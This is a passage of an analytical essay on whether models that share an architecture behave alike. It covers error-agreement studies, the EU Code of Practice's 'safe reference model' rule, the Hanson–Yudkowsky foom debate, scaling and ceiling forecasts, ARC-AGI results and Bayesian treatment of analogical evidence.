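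Suppose we know that one model wrongly answered C and that a second also got the question wrong. Learning that the two have the same architecture should modestly raise our estimate that the second also answered C, from about 40% to 47%.

The regression gives the architecture effect a standard error of 0.1 points. This is probably too small, because each model appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. All the properties together explain 34% of the variation in agreement.

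The researchers could not include architecture in their HELM analysis because companies often don't disclose it. Two models from the same developer agreed only 2.2 points more, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.6 points more. Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve. Another possible explanation for the agreement is that accurate models mostly fail on questions with tempting wrong answers or faulty answer keys, where any two models would be likely to agree.

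The team also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model chosen at random, about 20% got none. That share was somewhat higher when the firms used various models from one developer, but much higher when they all used the same model, so models from one developer are evidently far from interchangeable.

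### What "same architecture" meant in this comparison

Kim and colleagues took each model's architecture from a label on Hugging Face that tells software how to load it, such as "LlamaForCausalLM" or "Qwen2ForCausalLM". Nearly all these labels refer to transformers (one exception is a Falcon model built on Mamba). The regression therefore mostly compares transformer variants with one another and can't show how much transformers as a group differ from other designs.

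The labels also miss some close relationships. The list includes a version of the Chinese model InternLM that was "llamafied", or converted to Llama's format. Judging by its name, it has the same pretrained weights as an InternLM model elsewhere on the list, yet the regression counts the two as having different architectures. Several fine-tuned versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium are labeled Mistral, while Microsoft's own versions are labeled Phi-3. Mistakes like these would make the effect of sharing a label look smaller than it should.

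A bigger problem, which works in the opposite direction, is that the regression has no separate variable for shared pretrained weights. More than 40 of the 349 models have the Qwen2 label and exactly the same size as Qwen2.5-14B, at 14.77 billion weights. Most appear to be fine-tuned versions of that model or mixtures of such versions, which would mean they share pretrained weights as well as an architecture, even when their developers differ.

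Shared parent models could explain almost all of the effect Kim and colleagues found. Suppose architecture had no effect on agreement, but sharing a parent model added 15 points. If half the pairs with the same architecture label shared a parent and no other pairs did, the regression would still estimate an architecture effect of about 7.5 points. The true proportions are unknown, so this doesn't show that architecture has no effect. But the explanation is plausible, because in Tang and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the transfer of preferences dropped steeply once models no longer shared pretrained weights.

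Models that come from the same pretrained model don't always make similar mistakes. Bradley found that models tended to cluster by developer and family, with Anthropic's models in one group and most of Meta's Llama models in another. But for reasons he doesn't explain, the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was very different from every other model he tested, including the pretrained model it came from.

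### Predicting benchmark scores from design choices

Another way to measure how much architecture matters is to test how well it helps predict a model's scores. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected the published details of 92 open models with between 11 million and 110 billion weights. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who studied orbits.) All the models were pretrained from scratch and not fine-tuned, which avoids the problem of models sharing a parent.

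The researchers first predicted each model's scores from its size and the number of tokens it was trained on. They then added details of its architecture and training data. Few developers release their training data, so they also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt and used the mix of passages to estimate what it had been trained on. Where they could check these estimates against known data, the share of web-like text in the passages correlated at 0.92 with the real share.

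The table shows the average prediction error, in percentage points of accuracy, for models not used in the fitting. The first column of errors comes from predicting the median score for every model.

| Benchmark | Median score | Size and tokens | All details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
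| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Adding the details reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the details that reduced the error most on the same 92 models. On MMLU, size and tokens had already removed most of the error that could be removed.

Most of the useful details concerned data. Models with more computer code in their training data did better at programming, but those with more than roughly 20% to 25% code tended to do worse on language tasks. Architecture mattered mainly through features related to size, such as how many numbers represent each token. Other design choices, such as how the network rescales its activity or keeps track of word order, had minor effects on most benchmarks.

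Liu and colleagues also adjusted for one form of the bias towards publishing successes. The adjusted benefits of three popular design choices were about 1.5, 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. The largest, for grouped-query attention, was also among the less certain. The adjustment can't account for designs that developers tried and never reported.

The team trained small models to check its main findings about data, and the results largely agreed with the predictions, but it did not run similar checks on architecture. The study also left out state-space models and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), so it too compares only fairly conventional transformers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' controlled comparison of Llama and Mamba is better evidence that the choice of architecture matters less than the data.

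### Separating design from everything else

Models with the same design often come from the same company, which may reuse data and fine-tuning methods. They may also date from the same period, when many developers favoured similar designs and text collections. Developers sometimes train a model on text generated by another company's model, which can make the two alike even if their designs differ.

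Some of these connections are not publicly known. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test, too many for the match to be a coincidence. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Without information about how the companies built them, outsiders can't tell whether the models share weights, data or something else.

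A cleaner study would train each of several architectures on each of several datasets, with several random starts for every combination. With two architectures, three datasets and five starts, that makes 30 models and 435 pairs:

| Pairs with | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 60 | 150 |
| Different architectures | 75 | 150 |

If architecture matters, pairs in the top row should agree more than pairs below them in the same column. All the models would need to use the same tokenizer, start from random weights and reach similar accuracy, and none of the datasets should contain text written by another model in the study. Mayilvahanan and colleagues crossed architectures with datasets in this way, but they compared the models' losses, not their individual mistakes.

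This would be very expensive for models near the frontier. It would be cheaper to repeat Kim and colleagues' regression with a variable for shared parent models, or with only one model from each set of pretrained weights. Either change would remove what is probably the largest confounder, though neither would control for differences in data.

### When evidence about one model counts for another

The European Union's guidance for AI companies includes a version of this inference. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models and systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Companies that sign the Code agree to have independent outside evaluators test such a model, but they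 can skip this if the model is a "similarly safe or safer model" when compared with one already on the market or already assessed.

The same status removes the duty to give outside evaluators free access to the model after its release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the status also exempts the company from publishing summaries of its safety reports. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify for the risk of cyberattacks but not for the risk of biological weapons.

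The older model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions. It must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know enough about the model's characteristics, including "relevant architectural details". Under the Code, this second condition is presumed met for a company's own models, and for other models if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

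The new model must then meet conditions of its own:

- The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safety measures or other characteristics that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

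The company must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its conclusion in a report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

Under these rules, a model with a different architecture can qualify if the difference isn't expected to raise the risk, and a model with the same architecture fails if its benchmark scores are too high. The company has to run at least brief tests on the new model. This is much more cautious than arguing from architecture, and it fits the evidence that data and fine-tuning can make models of the same design behave differently.

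The third condition covers only differences the company knows about, and two models with equal benchmark scores can still behave differently in unusual situations. A model on sale before July 2025 can also serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, so a company could skip outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outside evaluator had tested.

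The provision appears to remain in place. In September 2026, the European Commission's website still presented the Code with the same three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

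## How have forecasters argued from shared architectures, and how did they fare?

Forecasters argue from existing systems to ones nobody has built because, unlike companies that follow the EU's Code, they have no new model to test. Some take a simple design's success as a sign that AI in general will advance quickly. Others take a system's failure as a sign of a limit that later systems with the same design will share.

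### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. It used one neural network where earlier versions had used two. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson that an AI system might one day improve very suddenly, which Hanson doubted. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the new program as evidence for his view.

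As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected that no single AI project would race ahead, because a system would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge about each subject and specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and a single laboratory built it from fairly simple parts. Yudkowsky was also impressed that, in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any of them.

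He called this only an element of evidence. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He also said that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that reality was more extreme than even his own view. He may be right, but his theory deserves less credit for a result he bet against.

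Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool, but said that most problems require complex combinations of tools, where the mass of detail matters much more. He said the best evidence would be the complexity of strong, broad systems once they exist.

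This reply answers most of Yudkowsky's argument. Simple programs had mastered narrow tasks before, so someone with Hanson's view could easily have expected one to master a board game. The reply explains less well why AlphaGo Zero improved when its designers removed human knowledge. If detail usually matters more than design, removing so much detail should have done some harm. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky's view, but it is weak evidence about tasks that a program can't practise against itself.

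Zvi, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, made the narrower forecast that the same method would work on chess with almost no changes. Another commenter, gjm, doubted it because almost any legal chess move can turn out to be the best one, so a fast search seemed more useful than a slow, careful judgement of each position. AlphaZero's win over Stockfish that December showed that Zvi was right. But gjm then estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish. By his rough arithmetic, that much extra power might have let Stockfish score 80% against its ordinary self, while AlphaZero had scored 64%. It was therefore still unclear how much of AlphaZero's success was due to its method rather than its processing power.

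### The 2008 debate

The disagreement began with blog posts in 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They argued about the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

Both used the word "architecture" broadly. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson used it to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small, modular ones. So a learning method could be part of an architecture, while facts and routines were content.

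Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose team wrote common-sense knowledge by hand as facts a program could combine. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that improved some of its own rules. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible, and thought that if architecture was overrated, a sudden leap from a better architecture was less likely.

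Yudkowsky replied that almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He suggested replacing every English name in an AI system with a random symbol and seeing what the system could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, because its moves don't depend on the names of the pieces, but Cyc would have almost nothing left. Hanson answered that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words with random symbols.

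They also disagreed about why humans had done so much better than chimpanzees. The two species have mostly the same brain areas, so Yudkowsky thought a fairly small change in architecture had made an enormous difference. Hanson thought the main change was that humans could pass on what they learned and add to it. He compared a mind to a city, arguing that few people would leave New York for a new city with a better street plan because most of a city's value is in its details.

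After a live debate in 2011, Hanson wrote that the key question was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were. If a few big ones remain, the team that finds them could get far ahead of everyone else. If progress depends on thousands of small improvements, many teams will contribute and benefit.

### Hanson's test applied to language models

Large language models are much broader than AlphaGo Zero, so they come closer to the evidence Hanson asked for. Their design favours Yudkowsky's view, because the same stack of nearly identical layers can translate, write programs and answer exam questions without a separate module for each. This should have surprised anyone who expected broad ability to require a complex combination of specialised parts.

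The training data of language models support Hanson's view. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go, whereas language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of both men's predictions, notes that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credited 18 people for work on data, more than for work on architecture. But Hanson had also thought that people would need to write the knowledge down by hand, as they did for Cyc, and language models learned it from ordinary text instead.

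Hanson's test doesn't produce a clear winner, because a language model's complexity depends on whether one measures its code or its trained weights. Yudkowsky could point to the code that defines the network, which can be short. Hanson could point to the weights, which are billions of numbers that can store many narrow rules, such as the ones Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic.

The speed of progress depends more on who has to supply the detail. Training produces that detail without engineers writing each rule, which weakens Hanson's case that complex systems must improve gradually. But training can do this only because people have spent centuries producing the text models learn from, so language models are poor evidence for Yudkowsky's view that accumulated human knowledge hardly matters.

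David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that aims to build AI that learns from experience without imitating human data. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), the reasoning is that tricks learned in chess wouldn't carry over to other fields, but the method of learning them might. So far, AlphaZero's success supports this only for board games, and the company has no product yet.

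### How the two men's predictions fared

The 2023 review searched the roughly 700 pages of the debate for predictions that later events could test.

| Question | Verdict of the review |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky was right that it isn't |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky's yes looks better, though both were very unsure |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | Hanson was right that they can |
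| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Hanson was right that they do |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson was right to stress computing power |
| Does the right architecture make human knowledge unimportant? | Unclear, perhaps slightly in Hanson's favour |
| Do simple designs work across many domains? | They seem to, but neither man clearly predicted it |

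*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged that Hanson had done a little better overall. Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. According to the review, the computation developers used for training doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020 and was nearly always key to better performance.

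In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that even two AI systems with the same architecture would have trouble exchanging knowledge, because each would form its own concepts of something as simple as an apple, so their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. Hanson expected sharing to become easier as the technology matured and designs became more alike, as they had with cars. The review sided with Hanson because most developers had settled on the transformer and could sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights.

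Some readers disagreed in comments on the review, pointing out that averaging depends on the two networks sharing their initial weights and early training, and most large language models don't share these. Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments also showed how much shared weights matter. Hanson correctly predicted that designs would converge, but as Yudkowsky argued, a common design isn't enough for two networks to combine what they have learned.

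Readers also disagreed about whether progress had come from a few insights or many small improvements. The review cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3. One commenter thought the main difference was more computing power, and expected a system with very simple code to match GPT-4 within two or three years. Even that might not settle the disagreement, because you can't tell from short code how many small improvements went into preparing the data. Another commenter concluded that if people still dispute who was right after seeing the outcome, the original predictions may have been too vague to score.

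### From GPT-2 to GPT-3 and beyond

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, extended the AlphaGo Zero argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that OpenAI had taken an ordinary transformer, added a lot of computation and beaten many specialised programs without fine-tuning. A year later, the company had made the model much better simply by making it bigger. Kokotajlo was less sure that this showed one project pulling far ahead, since GPT-3 was not the best system at many individual tasks. About a year after the comment, he judged that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of its rivals overall.

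GPT-3 is better evidence about broad systems than AlphaGo Zero is, but it supports only half of Yudkowsky's 2017 argument, because GPT-3's design was simple but it depended heavily on human writing. Its lead was also temporary, so it didn't resemble the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated.

The best-known forecast based on GPT-3 is in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020). *The Scaling Hypothesis* holds that neural networks keep absorbing data and computation as they grow, generalising better and gaining new abilities. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and Branwen noted that the returns had not diminished, though many people had expected them to. He forecast that the same approach would continue to work at much larger sizes.

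When GPT-3 came out, many people thought it was a disappointing result for such an expensive model. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen concluded that the hypothesis had held up. He was judging his own forecast, but in 2026 *Transformer* also reported that scaling was still working and that there was little hard evidence it would stop soon. The general forecast has done well so far.

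Forecasting how much computation a given ability will need is much harder. Hage, in *Scaling Hypothesis*, reports Branwen's estimate that GPT-3 made roughly twice as many errors as a person, and that closing the gap would take about 2,200,000 times as much computation. At GPT-3's estimated cost of $4.6 million, that comes to about $10 trillion. If the computation needed for a given result halved every 16 months, as Hage assumed, the cost would take about 28 years to fall back to $4.6 million. But this calculation assumes that developers would keep training models the same way, and they have since added other kinds of training.

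The success of the scaling hypothesis also isn't clearly a success for arguments from architecture. Branwen's claim was about neural networks in general, and the larger models shared the smaller ones' type of data and training objective as well as their design. Mamba closely matched Llama in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison, so a different architecture might have scaled too. The record gives good reason to expect that a larger model with the same training recipe will improve, but less reason to think that the transformer causes the improvement.

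### Claims that language models have a ceiling

Other forecasters looked at the same models and predicted that their abilities would be limited. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay written after GPT-3, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would more easily produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning but would stay weak at the reasoning itself.

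Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a broader claim in 2025. Transformer quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) reported in September that he still called them "not a viable path" to that goal.

LeCun favours the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA system compresses what it observes into a more abstract form, dropping unimportant details, and makes its predictions in that form instead of predicting the next token. He wants to combine it with a second system that acts and learns from the results. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 has moved objects that it hadn't seen before. Despite JEPA's name, much of its difference from next-token prediction is in the training objective, and engineers could build a JEPA system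 from transformer layers, so LeCun's objection is only partly about architecture.

A claim about a ceiling also has to specify what kind of system it covers, partly because the proved limits on transformers concern a single pass, and partly because a network that has only learned to predict text is very different from a finished product. Developers now put models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming or mathematical proofs, a program checks the answers, and training rewards the correct ones. *Transformer* credits this with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and using computers. Many products can also search the web, run code and reason at length before answering.

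LeCun's claim is about what can be achieved "just by scaling", so it doesn't cover systems that add reinforcement learning and tools. If such a system reached human level, he could fairly say that scaling alone had not done it. But that would also mean his claim had never ruled out rapid progress by the companies that build language models.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly AI systems can overcome an apparent limit. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places the solver in unfamiliar environments that work like small games, without explaining the rules. People can solve all of these environments, but *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score among leading AI models at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

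Later language models scored higher, so that low score didn't prove that language models lacked something essential. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The same model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation verified these scores on semi-private tasks, which it doesn't release to the public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

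Astra's score also depended on its harness, the software that presents the task to the model and manages its record of earlier steps. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the fairest basis for comparing companies. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing that record. A low score can therefore reflect a poor harness rather than a limit of the architecture.

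These results still don't show what a bare transformer can do. Companies publish little about the designs of their newest models, so outsiders can't tell how much Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra differ in architecture, training or the amount of reasoning they do. The failure in March could have come from a limit of the architecture only if the two models' architectures differ. Either way, it was a poor guide to what companies would release six months later.

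The scores are strong evidence against the prediction that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning, at least if the prediction covers finished products. Its author could reply that the improvement came from reinforcement learning. That may be correct, but it narrows the forecast from the future of language models to one way of training them.

### What the critics can still argue

The critics have a stronger case on how efficiently these systems learn. Transformer notes that the article's author got a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. Waymo's system isn't a language model, so the comparison suggests a weakness in current machine learning generally. But language models also need far more text than any person could read, and their weights normally stay fixed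 after training, so they don't keep learning from experience as people do.

Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can check the answer. Much human work has no clear right answer, and it may be hard to tell which of many actions led to a good result. *Transformer* reports that models still struggle with such work. It also describes a study in which transformers predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, even though their internal maps contained impossible routes. The orbit experiments had a similar result.

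None of this proves that transformers have a ceiling, and most of it concerns training as much as architecture. The critics' most defensible claim is that another approach could reach the same abilities with much less data and computation, and might then overtake language models. Some leading AI companies take this possibility seriously. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

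The rival approaches have not yet shown such an advantage across a broad range of tasks. Oliver Cameron, whose company builds general-purpose world models, told the publication Transformer that today's versions are roughly at the GPT-2 stage. He and his competitors will need much more data to improve them, and first-person video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text.

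## How far should one success move a forecast?

Yudkowsky called AlphaGo Zero's success an element of evidence for his view. To work out how much a success like that should count, a forecaster needs three numbers. The prior is the probability that the target system has the capability, judged before hearing about the source. The hit rate is the probability that the source would succeed if the target has the capability. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the source would succeed even if the target lacks it. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule then updates the forecast:

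new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Suppose the prior is 30%, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the source and target share only an architecture, suppose the hit rate is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 0.6. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these rates, 1.5, raises them to about 0.64, which is a forecast of about 39%. If the two systems also share a training objective and learned from similar data, the false-alarm rate might be only 0.2. With the same hit rate, the ratio is 4.5 and the forecast rises to about 66%.

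These numbers are illustrative. Researchers have measured few hit rates or false-alarm rates for AI capabilities, but experiments on networks show whether each number should go up or down.

### Choosing the numbers

The hit rate is high because whatever allows the target to do the task would probably help the source too. It is below 1 because one training run can miss a solution that another finds, and it should be lower still if the source is much smaller than the target or was trained on less data.

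When the systems share only an architecture, the false-alarm rate is high because the source may have succeeded because of data the target never had. For example, Chan and colleagues' transformers learned from examples in the prompt only if characters recurred often enough in their training data. Matching the data and objective removes most known reasons for one network to succeed where another fails. The main ones left are size, fine-tuning and the random starting weights, so a false-alarm rate of 0.2 seems more reasonable than 0.6.

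To see what the architecture contributes, we can add a case where the source has a different architecture but the same kind of data and objective. Pythia's features matched Mamba's almost as well as they matched another Pythia model's, so the numbers for this case should be only slightly worse.

| What source and target share | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio | Forecast, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
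| Architecture only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Objective and similar data only | 0.88 | 0.22 | 4.0 | 63% |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 66% |

With these illustrative numbers, sharing the architecture as well as the data adds only three percentage points to the forecast. A shared architecture should add much more when the task is exact recall from a very long text, because a state-space model can fail where a transformer trained on the same data succeeds.

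Kim and colleagues measured one such ratio, though for a different question. Among the released models they compared, sharing an architecture label multiplied the odds that two models chose the same wrong answer by 1.36. The ratio for architecture alone may be closer to 1, because many of those models probably also shared pretrained weights.

The forecast is most sensitive to the false-alarm rate when that rate is low. A rate of 0.1 instead of 0.2 raises the forecast from 66% to 79%, while a rate of 0.3 lowers it to 56%. Reducing the hit rate from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the forecast by only three percentage points. A forecaster should therefore spend most of the effort estimating how often a source like this would succeed when the target can't.

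It also helps to work out how far a failure would have moved the forecast. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.6, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and lowers the forecast from 30% to about 10%. The failure moves the forecast further than a success would because the success was likely anyway. With a much smaller source system, a success can move the forecast further. If the hit rate is 0.4 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1, a success raises the forecast from 30% to 63%, but a failure lowers it only to 22%. The research on planning fits this second pattern, since finding no planning in small language models was a poor guide to whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans.

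### When an analogy supports its conclusion

Simply counting similarities is not a sound way to arrive at a likelihood ratio. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the problem with counting through an example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

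Mary Hesse, who wrote about analogies in science in the 1960s, set three requirements for a good one. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally related to the property we want to infer. And the target must not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causal relations.

Two transformers easily meet the requirement of observable similarity. The causal requirement is harder to meet, because the source's architecture has to be part of the reason the source succeeded. The argument fails the last requirement if the target lacks something the source needed to succeed, such as the recurring characters in Chan's data.

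According to the encyclopedia, the causal requirement is too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he suggested testing whether it would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he didn't know what caused any of these properties.

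A case from pharmacology shows how a rare similarity can count for more than a general one. In 1934, Schaumann was testing a group of compounds that resembled morphine chemically. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and later tests on animals and people showed that it did. The chemical structure couldn't single out meperidine because the whole group shared it. The curved tail was better evidence because it rarely appeared with drugs that don't relieve pain. A shared architecture is more like the chemical structure, while a specific feature found inside both networks, such as an induction head, is more like the curved tail.

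Paul Bartha, a philosopher who developed Hesse's approach, focuses on how the shared properties are linked to the inferred one within each system. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that his criteria are qualitative, with no formal way to combine them into a precise conclusion, and that they depend on ambiguous words such as "essential" and "relevant". The philosopher John Norton argues that no general principle makes analogies work and that each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal schema. Bayes' rule combines the hit rate and false-alarm rate correctly, but a forecaster still has to get those rates from facts about networks.

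### The extrapolator's circle

Getting those facts can seem to require already knowing the answer. Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. We study a source because we can't study the target fully. But to justify extrapolating from the source to the target, we have to know that they are alike in the ways that matter, and if we knew the target that well, we wouldn't need the source.

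One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least about the two systems. An argument that relies only on the fact that two networks are both transformers has the same weakness.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* proposed for extrapolating from animals to people. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the source. They then compare source and target only at the steps where an important difference is likely, so they don't need to know the whole process in the target.

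Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. People exposed to them had more cancer, but that correlation could have had another cause, and a controlled trial would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poisons. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second, mice broke the poisons down very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rats, the poisons also attached to DNA and caused a particular mutation, which they also caused in human cells in the laboratory. These similarities made rats a better guide than mice to whether aflatoxins cause cancer in people.

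Rats had fewer damaged DNA sites than human cells did, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in people. Trott reasonably cautions that some of the difference may have come from the setting, since the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals.

Someone comparing two language models can use the same approach. Likely differences include how the models split numbers into tokens, how much earlier text they can use, what their training data contained and how their developers fine-tuned them, and some of these are easy to check. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues' orbit experiments showed that context length alone can change which quantities are easiest to read from a transformer, so any claim about mechanism needs a higher assumed false-alarm rate when the source and target have very different context lengths.

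The result of a late step can also show whether earlier steps worked. If a partly trained transformer can continue a random sequence that it has seen once before, it probably has both an induction head and the earlier head that supplies it with information, and a forecaster could infer this without examining either head.

This approach is limited for forecasting because researchers can't inspect a language model that nobody has trained yet. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and researchers had human cells to test. For a future model, the best substitutes are the developer's plans and a small pilot model trained on the same data, but these may leave out the step that changes with scale.

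### Ten successes of one design

When a design has succeeded in many domains, forecasters can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the successes are independent. Ten independent successes with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise a 30% forecast to 96%.

But the successes may all depend on a common factor, such as whether the design learns well wherever data are plentiful and a program can check the answers. In a simple model with invented numbers, the design succeeds in every domain of this kind if the factor is present, and in one in five if it is absent. The factor is present with probability 0.875 if the target has the capability and 0.5 if it doesn't. The successes are evidence about the target only through this factor.

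For a single success, the hit rate is 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the false-alarm rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. These rates match the first example, so one success has the same effect as before, but further successes have a different effect.

| Number of successes | Forecast if independent | Ratio with a common factor | Forecast with a common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.50 | 39% |
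| 2 | 49% | 1.69 | 42% |
| 10 | 96% | 1.75 | 43% |

After two successes, the factor is almost certainly present, so the other eight add very little evidence. Even certainty about the factor gives a ratio of only 0.875/0.5, or 1.75, so no number of similar successes can raise the forecast above 43%.

Real domains are less closely tied together than this, so the right forecast after ten successes probably lies between 43% and 96%. A forecast nearer the top of that range requires successes in domains that lack the common factor. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) explains that software agents benefit from conditions that software happens to satisfy. Developers can run thousands of copies of a programming environment at once and reset them after every attempt. They can't copy a kitchen that way or reset it after a robot breaks a plate. A new success at programming therefore adds little to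 a forecast about household robots, but a success in a domain with slow, expensive feedback would add more.

### Growth rates and levels across domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared progress in different domains using the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. METR had earlier found that the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and possibly every four months in 2024.

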